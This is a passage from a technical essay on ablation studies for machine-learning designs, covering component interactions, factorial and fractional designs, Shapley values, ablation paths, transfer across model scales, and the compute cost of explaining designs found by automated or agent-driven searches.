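A leave-one-out ablation can make two components look inert if either can replace the other. Suppose a baseline scores 0, adding either component A or component B raises the score to 4, and the full design with both scores 5. Removing either component from the full design lowers the score by 1 point. These losses add up to 2 points, although the full design is 5 points better than the baseline. In an insertion study, adding each component separately to the baseline raises the score by 4 points, and these gains add up to 8. Both sets of numbers are correct, because A adds 4 points to a design without B and 1 point to a design with B.

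### Redundancy, synergy and sign reversal

Write F(A) for the average score of the baseline with A added, F(A, B) for the score with both components and F(∅) for the score with neither. The *interaction* of A and B is the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects:

J = F(A, B) − F(A) − F(B) + F(∅)

In the example, J is 5 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −3. A negative interaction means *redundancy*, where the two components together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. A positive interaction means *synergy*, where they add more than that sum. *Sign reversal* occurs when a component helps in one design and hurts in another. In the table, the baseline always scores 0 and the full design always scores 5.

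| Relationship | A alone | B alone | Loss from removing A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 4 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Sign reversal | −2 | 3 | 2 | +4 |

A researcher who knows only the scores of the baseline and the full design can't tell these cases apart. *DAGLoop* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, proves a related result for a component that works only on top of another one. Without a score for the first component alone, it's impossible to tell whether the second helps or hurts. For example, if A and B together score 5, adding B helped if A alone scores 4 but hurt if A alone scores 6.

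Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, report a real case of sign reversal. They studied LPG, a program that plans sequences of actions, after an automatic tool had tuned its 66 settings for speed. On one set of planning problems, changing a particular setting to its tuned value, with no other changes, nearly tripled the average running time from 22.1 to 61.2 seconds, so an insertion study would have classed the setting as harmful. After four other changes, the same change shortened the time from 1.16 to 1.01 seconds.

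J also equals the leave-one-out effect of A minus its insertion effect, which is 1 − 4 = −3 in the example. Running both studies on a two-component design therefore measures the interaction. *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (2021) warns that changing one factor at a time can't detect interactions, which is true of either study alone. With three or more components, the difference between the two effects is the sum of all the joint effects that involve the component. Positive and negative joint effects can cancel, so equal leave-one-out and insertion effects don't prove that a component acts independently. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which studies a recommendation system, avoids part of this problem by calculating the interaction of two components separately for each setting of a third.

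Whether components interact also depends on the scale of measurement. If two components each double training speed and together quadruple it, adding their separate gains predicts only 3 times the original speed. The interaction is therefore +1 on an additive scale, but zero on a logarithmic one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures improvements to language-model training by how many times they reduce the compute needed, so it multiplies the separate gains. This predicts a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times, so the improvements are partly redundant even on a multiplicative scale.

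### Why the order of a cumulative table matters

Many papers present an ablation as a cumulative table, which starts from the baseline, adds one component per row and lists the gain from each. In the example, whichever of A and B is added first gets 4 points of credit, and the other gets 1. The total is 5 in either order, and a reader who sees only one table can't tell that the other order would divide the credit differently.

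A component gets more credit in an earlier row if it is redundant with the others, and in a later row if it has synergy with them. In the synergy case above, whichever component comes second gets all 5 points. The log of an agent's accepted edits has the same weakness, and there the search determines the order.

Order had a large effect in Fawcett and Hoos's results for LPG on another set of problems. Two of the tuned settings, vicinato and hpar_cut_neighb, control which changes to a plan the program considers. Changing only these two reduced the average time by about 24 seconds, from 29.4 to 5.3. Changing them after 24 other settings saved only 1.3 seconds, from 3.4 to 2.0. The redundancy remains when the gains are measured as ratios, since the pair made the program 5.5 times faster in the first case and 1.7 times faster in the second.

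Ten components can be added in about 3.6 million different orders, too many to report. Adding them in the reverse order as well requires only nine more versions, and large differences between the two tables would reveal many of the interactions.

### Testing every combination

A *full factorial design* involves training every combination of components. Two components give four versions, and each further component doubles the number. The *main effect* of a component is the average score of the versions that have it minus the average score of those that lack it. For A in the example, this is (4 + 5)/2 − (0 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Every training run contributes to every main effect.

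Interactions are harder to detect than single effects because J combines four averages instead of two. With n seeds per version and seed noise σ, the standard error of J is 2σ/√n, compared with 1.4σ/√n for the difference between two versions. Under the earlier formula for planning seeds, detecting an interaction as large as the seed noise takes about 32 seeds for each of the four versions, or 128 runs, while detecting a single effect of the same size takes about 32 runs in total.

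Omitting even two combinations can leave a paper's main claim untested. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, includes an exercise in which a draft paper tests an attention module, a fusion module and an extra loss term. The draft concludes that attention matters most because removing it lowers accuracy in every configuration. Adding attention raises accuracy by 0.179 from the baseline and by 0.177 when the extra loss is present. But the table omits the two combinations that have fusion without attention, so it doesn't show what attention adds to a design that already has fusion.

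The full design in the exercise scores 0.981. Removing fusion lowers the score by 0.125, and removing the extra loss lowers it by 0.079. The version with fusion and the extra loss but no attention is missing. If it scored 0.95, removing attention would lower the score by only 0.031, the smallest drop of the three.

### Testing a fraction of the combinations

In a *fractional factorial design*, the researcher trains only a chosen subset of the combinations. Suppose the example has a third component, C, that never has any effect. The researcher trains four of the eight combinations: A alone (4), B alone (4), C alone (0) and all three together (5). The estimated main effect of A is (4 + 5)/2 − (4 + 0)/2 = 2.5, which is correct. The estimated main effect of C is (0 + 5)/2 − (4 + 4)/2 = −1.5, which wrongly makes C look harmful.

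The error comes from the interaction of A and B. In the two versions with C, A and B are either both present or both absent, while each version without C has only one of them. Comparing versions with and without C therefore also compares versions where A and B match with versions where they differ. The design measures the sum of these two effects and can't separate them, which statisticians call *aliasing*. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) explains that each main effect in such a design is aliased with the interaction of the other two components. The results are correct only if those interactions are negligible.

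According to *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024), the art of planning such an experiment is to alias the effects that seem important with effects that are probably negligible. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) grades designs by their *resolution*:

- Resolution III: at least one main effect is aliased with an interaction of two components.
- Resolution IV: no main effect is aliased with such an interaction, but some of these interactions are aliased with each other.
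- Resolution V: main effects and two-component interactions are all separate from one another, though they may still be aliased with interactions of three or more.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a resolution IV design to test four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. The additions were a search tool for the simulator's documentation (R), a check that prevents the agent from finishing with an invalid file (S), the same check as a tool the agent can use while working (X), and a page of notes on the simulator's vocabulary (M). The researchers tested the eight combinations that contain an even number of additions. Each score measures similarity to a correct file on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three runs.

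| Without R | Score | With R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | R and M | 0.885 |
| S and M | 0.919 | R and S | 0.857 |
| X and M | 0.921 | R and X | 0.893 |
| S and X | 0.917 | All four | 0.885 |

Every version with the search tool scores lower than every version without it, and the tool's main effect is −0.037. The other main effects are between −0.008 and +0.011. Judging by the reported variation between runs, each main effect has a standard error of about 0.009, so only the search tool has a clear effect.

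These eight scores can't separate the interaction of R and S from the interaction of X and M. The four versions in which R and S are both present or both absent are also the four in which X and M are both present or both absent. Those versions score 0.010 lower on average than the other four, and either interaction could be the cause.

The researchers also tested a ninth version, with S, X and M but not R. The two explanations predict scores for it that differ by 0.010, but its average score has a standard error of about 0.010, so this test can't show which is right. The difference is so close to the noise that there may be no interaction to explain.

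Researchers usually separate aliased effects by testing more versions, but *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) describes three classes of experimental design in which reanalyzing the existing results can separate them.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes a fractional design for testing five components in small language models: a gate on the attention output, the Muon optimizer, extra normalization, small expert networks that each process part of the input, and Gated DeltaNet in place of six attention layers. The researchers trained 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. The largest gains mostly added up, but some smaller interactions appeared with both seeds.

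This suggests that simple ablations may work reasonably well for components that people proposed separately. Interactions may be more common in discovered designs, because a search keeps each edit based on how well it works with the edits already there.

### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value* of a component is its average gain over all the orders in which the components could be added. In the example, A gains 4 points when it comes first and 1 point when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5, and so is B's. For component i in a design with n components, the formula is:

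φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [F(S with i) − F(S)]

The sum covers every subset S of the other components, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) applies the same rule to training examples and describes it as the leave-one-out effect averaged over all subsets.

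With two components, a component's Shapley value equals its main effect in a full factorial design. With more than two, they can differ, because the main effect weights every combination of the other components equally, while the Shapley value gives the same total weight to each size of combination.

Wever and colleagues, who used Shapley values to measure the benefit of tuning, also define them for an ablation that compares a default configuration with a tuned one. The values always add up to the total gain, components that contribute equally get equal values, and a component that never changes the score gets zero. If the score is a weighted sum of two measures, each component's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those measures. No other way of dividing the gain has all four properties. In the three-component example, A and B would each get 2.5 and C would get 0, which avoids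 the false result for C.

A's Shapley value in the example is 2.5 points, but no change to the design alters its score by that amount. Deleting A lowers the score by 1 point, and adding it to the baseline raises the score by 4. Shapley values also hide how components interact. Both components get 2.5 in the independence, redundancy and synergy cases of the earlier table. In the sign-reversal case, A gets (−2 + 2)/2 = 0, the same as a component with no effect, although removing it from the full design lowers the score by 2 points.

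*SaSi* (2025) reports positive Shapley values for two components of a program that finds particles in microscope images, and describes their contributions as complementary. Positive values alone don't show that the contributions are complementary, since redundant components can have them too.

*Interaction indices* supply the missing information. The index for a pair averages its interaction over different settings of the other components, so a positive value indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. The most detailed version gives a separate term to every subset S of the components:

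m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · F(L), summed over every subset L of S

For a pair, m is the interaction J. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the components it involves, so A gets its own 4 points plus half of the −3. Ten components have 1,013 joint terms, which is too many to interpret. Wever and colleagues also found many joint terms among hyperparameters, but those involving at most three hyperparameters were enough to reproduce the scores closely.

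An exact calculation requires a score for every subset of parts, which means as many versions as a full factorial design. Wever and colleagues suggest taking those scores from a surrogate, which works for numerical settings that a search has sampled widely. For a list of code edits, researchers would usually have to train every version or estimate the averages from a random sample of orders.

### Following a path between two configurations

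The *ablation path* of Fawcett and Hoos requires fewer versions than a full factorial design. The researcher starts from the default configuration and tries, one at a time, each of the changes that lead to the tuned one. The researcher keeps the change with the best result, then tries the remaining changes on top of it in the next round. With p changes, the first round tests p versions, the second p − 1, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2. Ten changes take 55 versions instead of 1,024.

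The researchers cut computing time further by dropping poor candidates before running them on every problem, which made the analysis four to seven times faster on two of their solvers. In *Efficient Parameter Importance Analysis via Ablation with Surrogates*, Biedenkapp, Lindauer and colleagues (2017) replaced the runs with predictions from a surrogate model and report speed-ups of 33 to 14,727 times.

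Fawcett and Hoos analysed five pairings of a solver with a problem set. In each, the tuning tool had changed between 20 and 35 settings, but four or fewer of those changes were enough to produce more than 95% of the gain. In SPEAR, the logic solver that Hutter and colleagues also studied, changing the rule for choosing the next variable produced 99.92% of the gain by itself.

These percentages depend on the scale. The score is the average running time, with each unsolved problem counted as ten times the time limit, so preventing a few failures outweighs many small improvements in speed. On LPG's first problem set, one change lowered the average from 38.1 to 1.5 seconds, which was 97.7% of the gain. The remaining changes then cut the average by more than half, so on a logarithmic scale the first change accounts for 79% of the gain.

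Choosing a path one change at a time can also leave components that work better together until too late. The setting hpar_cut_neighb matters only at certain values of vicinato, and changing vicinato alone often gains little. On the same problem set, these two settings came last on the path, even though the final change cut the remaining time by about a third. Fawcett and Hoos propose changing such a setting together with the one that activates it. In preliminary tests, this moved the pair much closer to the start.

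Fawcett and Hoos also follow the path in the opposite direction, from the tuned configuration back to the default, undoing the least damaging change first. On the problem set where vicinato and hpar_cut_neighb saved 24 seconds, one direction identified this pair, which provides 88% of the gain by itself, and the other identified a different pair, which provides 86%. The settings within the first pair are synergistic, but the two pairs are largely redundant, so there is no single correct answer to which two settings explain the improvement.

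A path can also connect two good configurations. The best and second-best configurations of SPEAR averaged 1.3 and 2.3 seconds, but one version on the path between them, which combined settings from both, averaged 93.6 seconds. Settings that work well within each configuration can therefore work badly when mixed. Changing the settings in another order might have avoided the slowest versions, so this result doesn't prove that every path between the two includes a version this slow.

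### Removing a whole group

The final step of Jain and Linares's audit is the remedy that needs the fewest versions. It removes all the components that seemed inert together and retrains what is left. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 points would make both A and B look inert, but removing both would lower the score by 5 points and reveal the mistake. If the score doesn't change, the design can do without the whole group, although a helpful component and a harmful one may have cancelled out. If the score falls, something in the group matters, but the test can't show whether the components interact.

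In Jain and Linares's rendezvous problem, undoing four of the agent's nine edits together worsened the design, although undoing each one alone had shown no effect. The task is to bring a spacecraft to a target with no obstacle in the way, and the score is the average final distance from the target. The baseline averaged 4.04 metres, and the agent's final design averaged 0.101 metres over ten seeds. The four edits changed batch size, weight decay, activation function and gradient clipping, and undoing them all raised the error to 0.192 metres. Jain and Linares conclude that these edits matter only in combination, and they kept all four.

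The reported numbers don't establish that the edits interact. The audit counted an edit as inert if undoing it worsened the result by less than 0.13 metres, half the baseline's seed noise of 0.26 metres. Undoing all four edits together worsened the result by 0.091 metres, which is below the threshold for even a single edit. Four independent effects of about 0.023 metres each could explain this, as could one edit with an effect of 0.091 metres and three with none.

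The final design varied by only 0.007 metres between seeds, about a thirty-seventh of the baseline's noise. The loss of 0.091 metres is 13 times that variation, so it is probably real. To test for an interaction, the researchers would have to undo each edit separately, measure the four losses precisely, and compare their sum with 0.091. If the sum is about the same, there is no evidence of a net interaction. If it is much smaller, the edits are redundant, because the others largely make up for the loss of any one. If it is much larger, they are synergistic, because undoing one edit also removes some of the benefit of the others.

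The audit rule requires two seeds before it drops an edit, so the project's records should already contain the four separate losses, although the paper doesn't report them. If the altered designs vary as little as the final one, and the figure of 0.192 is also an average over ten seeds, the difference between the sum of the separate losses and the joint loss would have a standard error of about 0.012 metres. Using ten seeds for each of the four versions would take 32 more training runs and reduce the standard error to about 0.008 metres. Either standard error would be small enough to distinguish four independent effects from a loss that appears only when all four edits are gone. The altered designs may vary more than the final one, since the much less accurate baseline does, so the researchers should also measure their noise.

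## Do the same parts matter at other scales and in other codebases?

A component's effect can depend on the conditions of the experiment as well as on the other components. Ablating a small network on one dataset and in one codebase measures the effect only under those conditions. The effect may shrink, vanish or change sign in a larger network or with better settings, even if the original measurement used many seeds.

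### What can change the result

Some components make up for something a small network lacks. Primer's wider feed-forward part, which helps only in small models, is probably an example. Repeating the ablation at several sizes would reveal such components, because their effect would shrink as the network grew.

A component can also become harmful in a larger network. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested HybridNorm, which changes where the network normalizes its feed-forward part. In a language model with 24 layers and 1.2 billion weights, HybridNorm raised the average score on 12 tests by 0.7 points, about three times the seed noise. In a model with 28 layers and 3 billion weights, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds. The researchers attribute this to a known tendency of this kind of normalization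 to amplify variance as layers are added. They used the same training settings at both sizes, so a lower learning rate might have prevented the failure.

A component that only compensates for a badly chosen learning rate may seem essential in one codebase and have no effect in another with a better default. Short training runs can also favour components that mainly help early in training, and running more seeds does not correct this bias.

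### How few Transformer modifications transferred

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in a single Google codebase. Their baseline had 223 million weights, and where they could, they kept each variant's number of weights or amount of computation about the same as the baseline's. They trained each model to fill in missing stretches of web text, then trained it further on three language tasks. They also trained each variant separately to translate English into German.

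Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small, such as a new activation function, or else added weights or slowed the model down. Several other helpful changes originated in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. This suggests that whether a change helps can depend on details of the surrounding code that its inventors may never have noticed.

Errors in rebuilding the modifications could produce the same pattern. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Untuned settings are harder to rule out because, with few exceptions, the variants used the baseline's settings. The researchers tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. This result doesn't rule out untuned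 settings as the explanation for the other 40 variants.

The Evolved Transformer, the architecture from David So's earlier search, was among the designs that failed to transfer. It ended with a loss of 1.863, against 1.838 for the baseline, and completed about 12% fewer training steps per second. So and colleagues later tested it in the T5 codebase with equal training time. It beat the ordinary Transformer on short news sentences with 35 million weights, but on web text with 110 million weights the two performed about the same (perplexities of 19.84 and 19.82). Both the size and the text changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change removed the advantage.

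The results for Swish, an activation function also found by automated search, depend on what surrounds it. When Swish replaced ReLU, the loss rose slightly, from 1.838 to 1.847. SwiGLU, which uses Swish inside a gate (one projection of the input multiplied by another), reached 1.789. A gate with no activation function reached 1.798, so most of SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU seems to come from the gate. Swish appears to lower the loss by 0.009 inside the gate, the same amount by which the loss rose when Swish replaced ReLU. Each final loss comes from one run, so these two small differences could be noise.

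### Squared ReLU after Primer

In So and colleagues' own tests, Primer's advantage showed little sign of fading with model size. The table shows how much Primer lowered perplexity relative to the original Transformer and to Transformer++, which adds three later improvements. All the models ran in the T5 codebase.

| Weights | Text | Reduction from Transformer | Reduction from Transformer++ |
|---|---|---|---|
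| 35 million | News sentences | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 110 million | Web text | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| 537 million | Web text | 6.8% | 2.7% |

At the largest size in the table, Primer also had 10% more training time than the Transformer and 5% more than Transformer++. So and colleagues emphasise instead that Primer matched the original model's final perplexity with 4.2 times less compute. This ratio makes the growth look larger than it is, because the loss of a model of fixed size falls very slowly late in training, and even a small lead in perplexity takes a great deal of extra training to match. They acknowledge that anyone could inflate the ratio by training the baseline for longer than necessary, and they copied a published training setup to avoid choosing the length themselves.

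These comparisons all test the whole design, so they can't show whether squared ReLU and the convolution each matter at every size. The design's advantage also depends on the task. When So and colleagues repeated Narang and colleagues' fill-in-the-gap training with Primer-EZ in the half of the network that produces the output, the loss was 1.787, compared with 1.792 for Transformer++ and 1.838 for the original Transformer. Primer-EZ was run only once, so a gap of 0.005 between it and Transformer++ is effectively a tie.

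Zhao and colleagues tested squared ReLU by itself, as one of 19 modifications to a modern language model. The models with 1.2 billion weights were each trained on 23 billion tokens, and none of the modifications got its own tuning. The baseline used SwiGLU, which made this a harder comparison than the one with ReLU in Primer's ablation. With the same number of weights, squared ReLU scored 48.78% on the 12 tests and the baseline averaged 48.29%.

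The gap is 2.36 times the baseline's seed noise, but it isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing 19 modifications. The evidence is weak even without that correction. Squared ReLU was run with only one seed, and the noise is estimated from three baseline runs. A t-test that accounts for both gives p ≈ 0.18.

In the models with 3 billion weights, squared ReLU led the baseline by 0.9 points, again with one seed. Six other promising modifications led by 1.0 to 1.7 points. All seven comparisons use the same baseline run, so an unlucky baseline run would have made every modification look good. These results suggest that squared ReLU is about as good as SwiGLU at these sizes, and perhaps slightly better. A component can therefore matter a lot when the alternative is ReLU, but be easy to replace once a better alternative exists. Zhao and colleagues did not test Primer's convolution.

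By 2026, squared ReLU had become the default in Karpathy's *autoresearch* script. Wijaya kept it in the baseline, and the agents replaced it with SwiGLU or its relative GeGLU. Wijaya lists this as one of four changes that helped on text, proteins and molecules. The others were sharing keys and values across attention heads, learning how strongly each layer contributes, and giving every layer, rather than every second one, its own extra embeddings.

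The agents' choice seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' result, but the two experiments differ. Wijaya's models had 8.6 million weights and trained for five minutes. The agents also kept a change after a single better score, and no rule required them to hold the number of weights constant. A gated function needs three weight matrices where squared ReLU needs two, so at the same inner width the feed-forward part has 50% more weights. A researcher could test whether the gate itself helped by putting squared ReLU back into the agents' final designs, widening the feed-forward part to restore the lost weights, and training both versions with several seeds.

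### Lion against tuned optimizers

Lion beat AdamW in the paper that introduced it. Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers, including Lion, on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For models of up to about 500 million weights, they adjusted one setting at a time until no change helped, then extrapolated the best settings to the largest model. After this tuning, Lion and the other optimizers that treat each weight separately were close to AdamW, with an average speed-up below 1.2 times. The fastest optimizers, such as Muon, multiply gradients by whole matrices. Lion still needs less memory than AdamW.

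Lion's performance relative to other optimizers also depends on the batch size. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 124 million weights on batches of 16,000, 131,000 and 262,000 tokens. They expected Lion to do poorly with the smallest batches, because noise in the gradient can easily flip the sign of an update. Lion improved greatly with batches of 131,000 tokens and beat AdamW in runs of one or two billion tokens. With the largest batches, it was in a close group just behind the best two optimizers. Lion also needed large batches in the original image experiments.

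The benchmark includes Signum, which takes the sign of a single average and so resembles Lion without its second averaging factor. Signum also improved greatly with larger batches, so the dependence on batch size probably comes from taking the sign, which both optimizers do.

The two benchmarks produced different rankings of other optimizers, although both teams tuned carefully. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS, a variant of AdamW that reduces gradient noise, did better than Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the difference, since their batches contained at least 400,000 tokens and the other team's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches. For larger models, where the batch sizes were closer, they attribute the difference to the other team's lower learning rates.

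A baseline tuned for one length of training may also be badly tuned for another. Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW worked better in their longer runs with a β₂ of 0.999 than with the usual 0.95. β₂ sets how quickly the weight on past squared gradients decays. A new optimizer that averages over a longer period could therefore look better than AdamW only because AdamW's average was too short.

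Comparisons of whole optimizers don't show which parts of Lion matter at larger sizes. *OmniOpt* (2026) describes a more detailed experiment for Muon, which ablates its individual operations and examines how they combine across scales and architectures. The same approach would show whether Lion with its second averaging factor, which mattered in the original ablation, still outperforms a tuned single-factor version in a billion-weight model.

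### Moving 41 innovations between text, proteins and molecules

Wijaya classed an innovation as universal if moving it to other kinds of data worsened the score by less than 1%. All 41 innovations met this criterion. Wijaya had predicted that 35% would, and reports that if that rate were correct, the chance of all 41 passing would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The tolerance is large compared with the improvements the searches found. The table compares 1% of the full agent's average score with its total gain over the unmodified baseline.

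| Data | Total gain (bits per byte) | Gain as share of baseline score | 1% tolerance as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.0299 | 2.6% | 38% |
| Molecule strings | 0.0102 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Proteins | 0.0098 | 0.25% | 405% |

On proteins, undoing everything the agent had done would worsen the score by only about a quarter of a percent, which would still pass the test. On text, if three edits each contributed a third of the gain, removing one would worsen the score by less than 0.9%, so an innovation that lost its whole benefit when transferred could still count as universal. The tiny p-value doesn't solve this problem, because it only rules out a pass rate of 35% on a test that even a useless innovation could pass.

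The test does show that none of the innovations did serious damage on unfamiliar data. To show that their benefits transfer, a researcher would add each innovation to the unmodified baseline on the new data and compare the gain with that on the original data. The tolerance should be a fraction of the original gain, and the experiment needs enough seeds to measure it.

Wijaya's tests of whole architectures are more informative. The best architecture from the molecule searches scored 0.02% better on text than the best one from the text searches. The text searches had improved the score by 2.6%, so an architecture found on molecules apparently helps just as much on text. The protein architecture did 0.80% worse on text, which is within the tolerance but equals about 30% of the average gain on text. On molecules, the protein architecture did 0.71% better than the one found on molecules. The published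 table gives no ranges for these figures, so some of the differences may be noise.

These results still support Wijaya's view that the architectures differ mainly because each search took a different path, but they are much weaker evidence that all 41 innovations are useful everywhere.

### What a short run predicts

Wijaya compared five-minute runs with two-hour runs for 20 random architectures, all trained on molecule strings, and found a rank correlation of 0.54. With so few architectures, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

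If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.54 means that the better of two architectures after five minutes has about a 69% chance of still being better after two hours, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The chance is probably lower in an ablation, because a design and the same design without one component are usually much more alike than the 20 architectures, which ranged from three to eight layers and from 128 to 512 numbers per position. Wijaya therefore recommends using the short runs to find large improvements, not to rank similar designs. The check also provides no direct evidence about text or proteins.

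Narang and colleagues' results include a similar comparison with much longer runs. They recorded the loss of every variant after an eighth of the training, averaged over five runs, and again at the end. Most variants that were clearly better or worse than the baseline at the first point were still so at the end. One exception was the mixture of softmaxes, which combines several sets of predictions for the next word. Its loss was 0.045 higher than the baseline's at the first point, a gap far larger than the noise, but 0.017 lower at the end. Transparent attention, another variant, was level with the baseline early on but finished with a loss 0.036 higher. More seeds at the early point would only have increased confidence in the wrong result for the mixture of softmaxes.

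A smaller model can also serve as a proxy for a larger one. Nine of Zhao and colleagues' modifications trained successfully at both 1.2 billion and 3 billion weights, and each either helped at both sizes or hurt at both. But the seven that helped ranked differently at the two sizes, with a rank correlation of −0.27. With only seven modifications and mostly single runs, that figure can't be distinguished from zero. The smaller model seems useful for discarding bad modifications but of little use for choosing among good ones.

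Even after full training, the loss can be a poor proxy for what a model can do. Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention, which makes the weights on earlier words add up to one, with a function that has no such constraint. The loss rose by only 2.4%, but the average test score fell from 48% to 32%. Another modification raised the loss by 13% but lowered the score by only 6 points. An ablation scored on loss alone would have wrongly ranked the second change as more harmful.

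## What does it cost to explain every discovered design?

Testing a component at several model sizes, with enough seeds at each, multiplies the number of training runs. The search also took many runs, so its total is a useful yardstick for the cost of an explanation. For a design with k components and s seeds per version, the main kinds of study require:

- leave-one-out: k × s runs
- insertion: k × s runs
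- removing every pair of components: k(k − 1)/2 × s runs, on top of the leave-one-out study
- full factorial: 2ᵏ × s runs
- re-search: as many runs as the original search, times the number of repeats

Leave-one-out and insertion studies also need scores for the full design and the baseline. The counts exclude these scores because researchers normally have them already.

### Primer and an overnight agent search

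The Primer search tried about 25,000 candidates at an average of 1.1 hours each, for a total of 27,500 hours on TPUv2 chips. This total, which So and colleagues report as 1,145.8 days, apparently excludes retraining the best hundred candidates. At 24 hours each, that would add 2,400 hours.

The table compares what it would take to explain Primer's seven main modifications with what it would take to explain the 20 accepted edits from a small agent search of 100 five-minute runs. It assumes three seeds per version, and 24-hour runs for Primer.

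| Study | Primer (TPUv2 hours) | Share of Primer search | Agent (runs) | Share of agent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 504 | 1.8% | 60 | 60% |
| Leave-one-out and insertion | 1,008 | 3.7% | 120 | 120% |
| Removing every pair | 1,512 | 5.5% | 570 | 570% |
| Full factorial | 9,216 | 34% | 3.1 million | 31,000 times the search |
| Three repeated searches | 82,500 | 300% | 300 | 300% |

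For a leave-one-out study, the share is:

cost of study / cost of search = (k × s / N) × (length of an ablation run / average length of a trial)

N is the number of trials in the search, and the price of an hour of computing cancels out. An ablation run for Primer takes about 22 times as long as the average trial, but only seven main modifications needed explaining after 25,000 trials. In the agent search, all runs take the same time, but one trial in five produces an edit that needs explaining.

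Primer's percentages are low even though early stopping and the seven-hour limit had already cut the compute for its search by a factor of about 21. Stopping early can't reduce an ablation's compute as much, because a search only has to identify weak candidates, while an ablation has to measure how much worse they are.

The agent's 60 runs would take five hours on one machine, while a full factorial experiment would take 30 years. Many agents also accept fewer edits. Ning and colleagues' agents kept 36 edits from 900 trials on Parameter Golf and five from 200 on NanoChat-D12. Leave-one-out studies with three seeds per edit would add 12% more runs to the first search and 7.5% more to the second.

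Three seeds per version are enough to detect only large effects. Detecting an effect equal to the seed noise takes 16 seeds per version. At that rate, testing 20 edits and the full design takes 336 runs, more than three times as many as the whole agent search.

Jain and Linares put more work into checking their docking design than into finding it. The search took 23 experiments. For the audit, they trained the baseline and two candidates with ten seeds each. The audit's rules also require at least 12 runs to test the seven edits one at a time, which brings the total to at least 42 runs, not counting the final check of the simplified recipe.

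Whether to run ablations or repeat the search also depends on how much compute each takes. Repeating the Primer search once takes 27 times as much compute as the leave-one-out and insertion studies together. In the agent example, repeating the search takes 100 runs and the two studies take 120, so someone who wants to know whether the search could have found other good designs may do better to repeat it.

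### When one run is expensive

So and colleagues report that the Primer search took 2.14 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Training a single Transformer with 1.9 billion weights took 2.96 × 10²², nearly 14 times as many. The Primer they trained at that size still had four modifications, so removing each one in turn, with a single seed, would take about as much computation as 55 searches. This is probably why their larger comparisons test Primer only as a whole.

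Running each version with only one seed also makes small effects hard to detect. An effect must be about four times the seed noise for an 80% chance of detection. *Pre-training under infinite compute* measured noise of about 0.008 in the loss of a model with 300 million weights. If the noise is similar in a larger model, the effect must be at least 0.032. Adding Primer's convolution, one of its two most valuable parts, to a Transformer with 35 million weights lowered the loss by 0.034. A single pair of large runs would only just detect an effect of that size.

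It therefore makes sense to run most of the ablations on smaller models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. If the text grows in proportion to the weights, a model a tenth of the size takes a hundredth of the compute to train. A leave-one-out study of ten components with three seeds would then take 30% of the compute of one full-size run. The researcher can then drop the components that seem to have no effect and train the original and reduced designs once each at full size.

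This last comparison can show that a dropped component matters in large models, because the reduced design should then do worse. The researcher can find that component by restoring half of the dropped components at a time. However, the comparison can't show that a kept component matters only in small models. Primer's wider feed-forward part would have stayed in the design if So and colleagues had not tested it at larger sizes.

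If a search ran 20 large trials and accepted five edits, a leave-one-out study with three seeds would take 15 more large runs, 75% as many as the search itself. The researcher should therefore first check whether the whole gain appears in a smaller model. If it does, an ablation at that size is a reasonable start. If it disappears, the design depends on scale, and only large runs can explain it.

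### Removing groups first

One way to save runs is to remove several components at once, and test them separately only if the score falls. If a fraction p of the components are load-bearing and the groups have g members, the expected number of versions per component is:

1/g + 1 − (1 − p)ᵍ

If one component in ten matters, testing 20 components in groups of four first reduces the expected number of versions to test from 20 to about 12. If three in ten matter, even the best group size barely reduces the number. Testing groups first would have helped little in Jain and Linares's two problems, where five of nine edits and two of seven mattered. It would work well for the solvers that Fawcett and Hoos studied, where at most four of 20 to 35 changes produced nearly all the gain. When a single change accounts for the whole gain, removing half of the remaining candidates at each step finds it among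 32 in five steps.

Effects can cancel out within a group, and the result also depends on how the researcher forms the groups. The test reveals two redundant components only if both are in the same group, so it makes sense to group components with similar jobs, such as two that seem to stabilise training.

### Adding seeds only when needed

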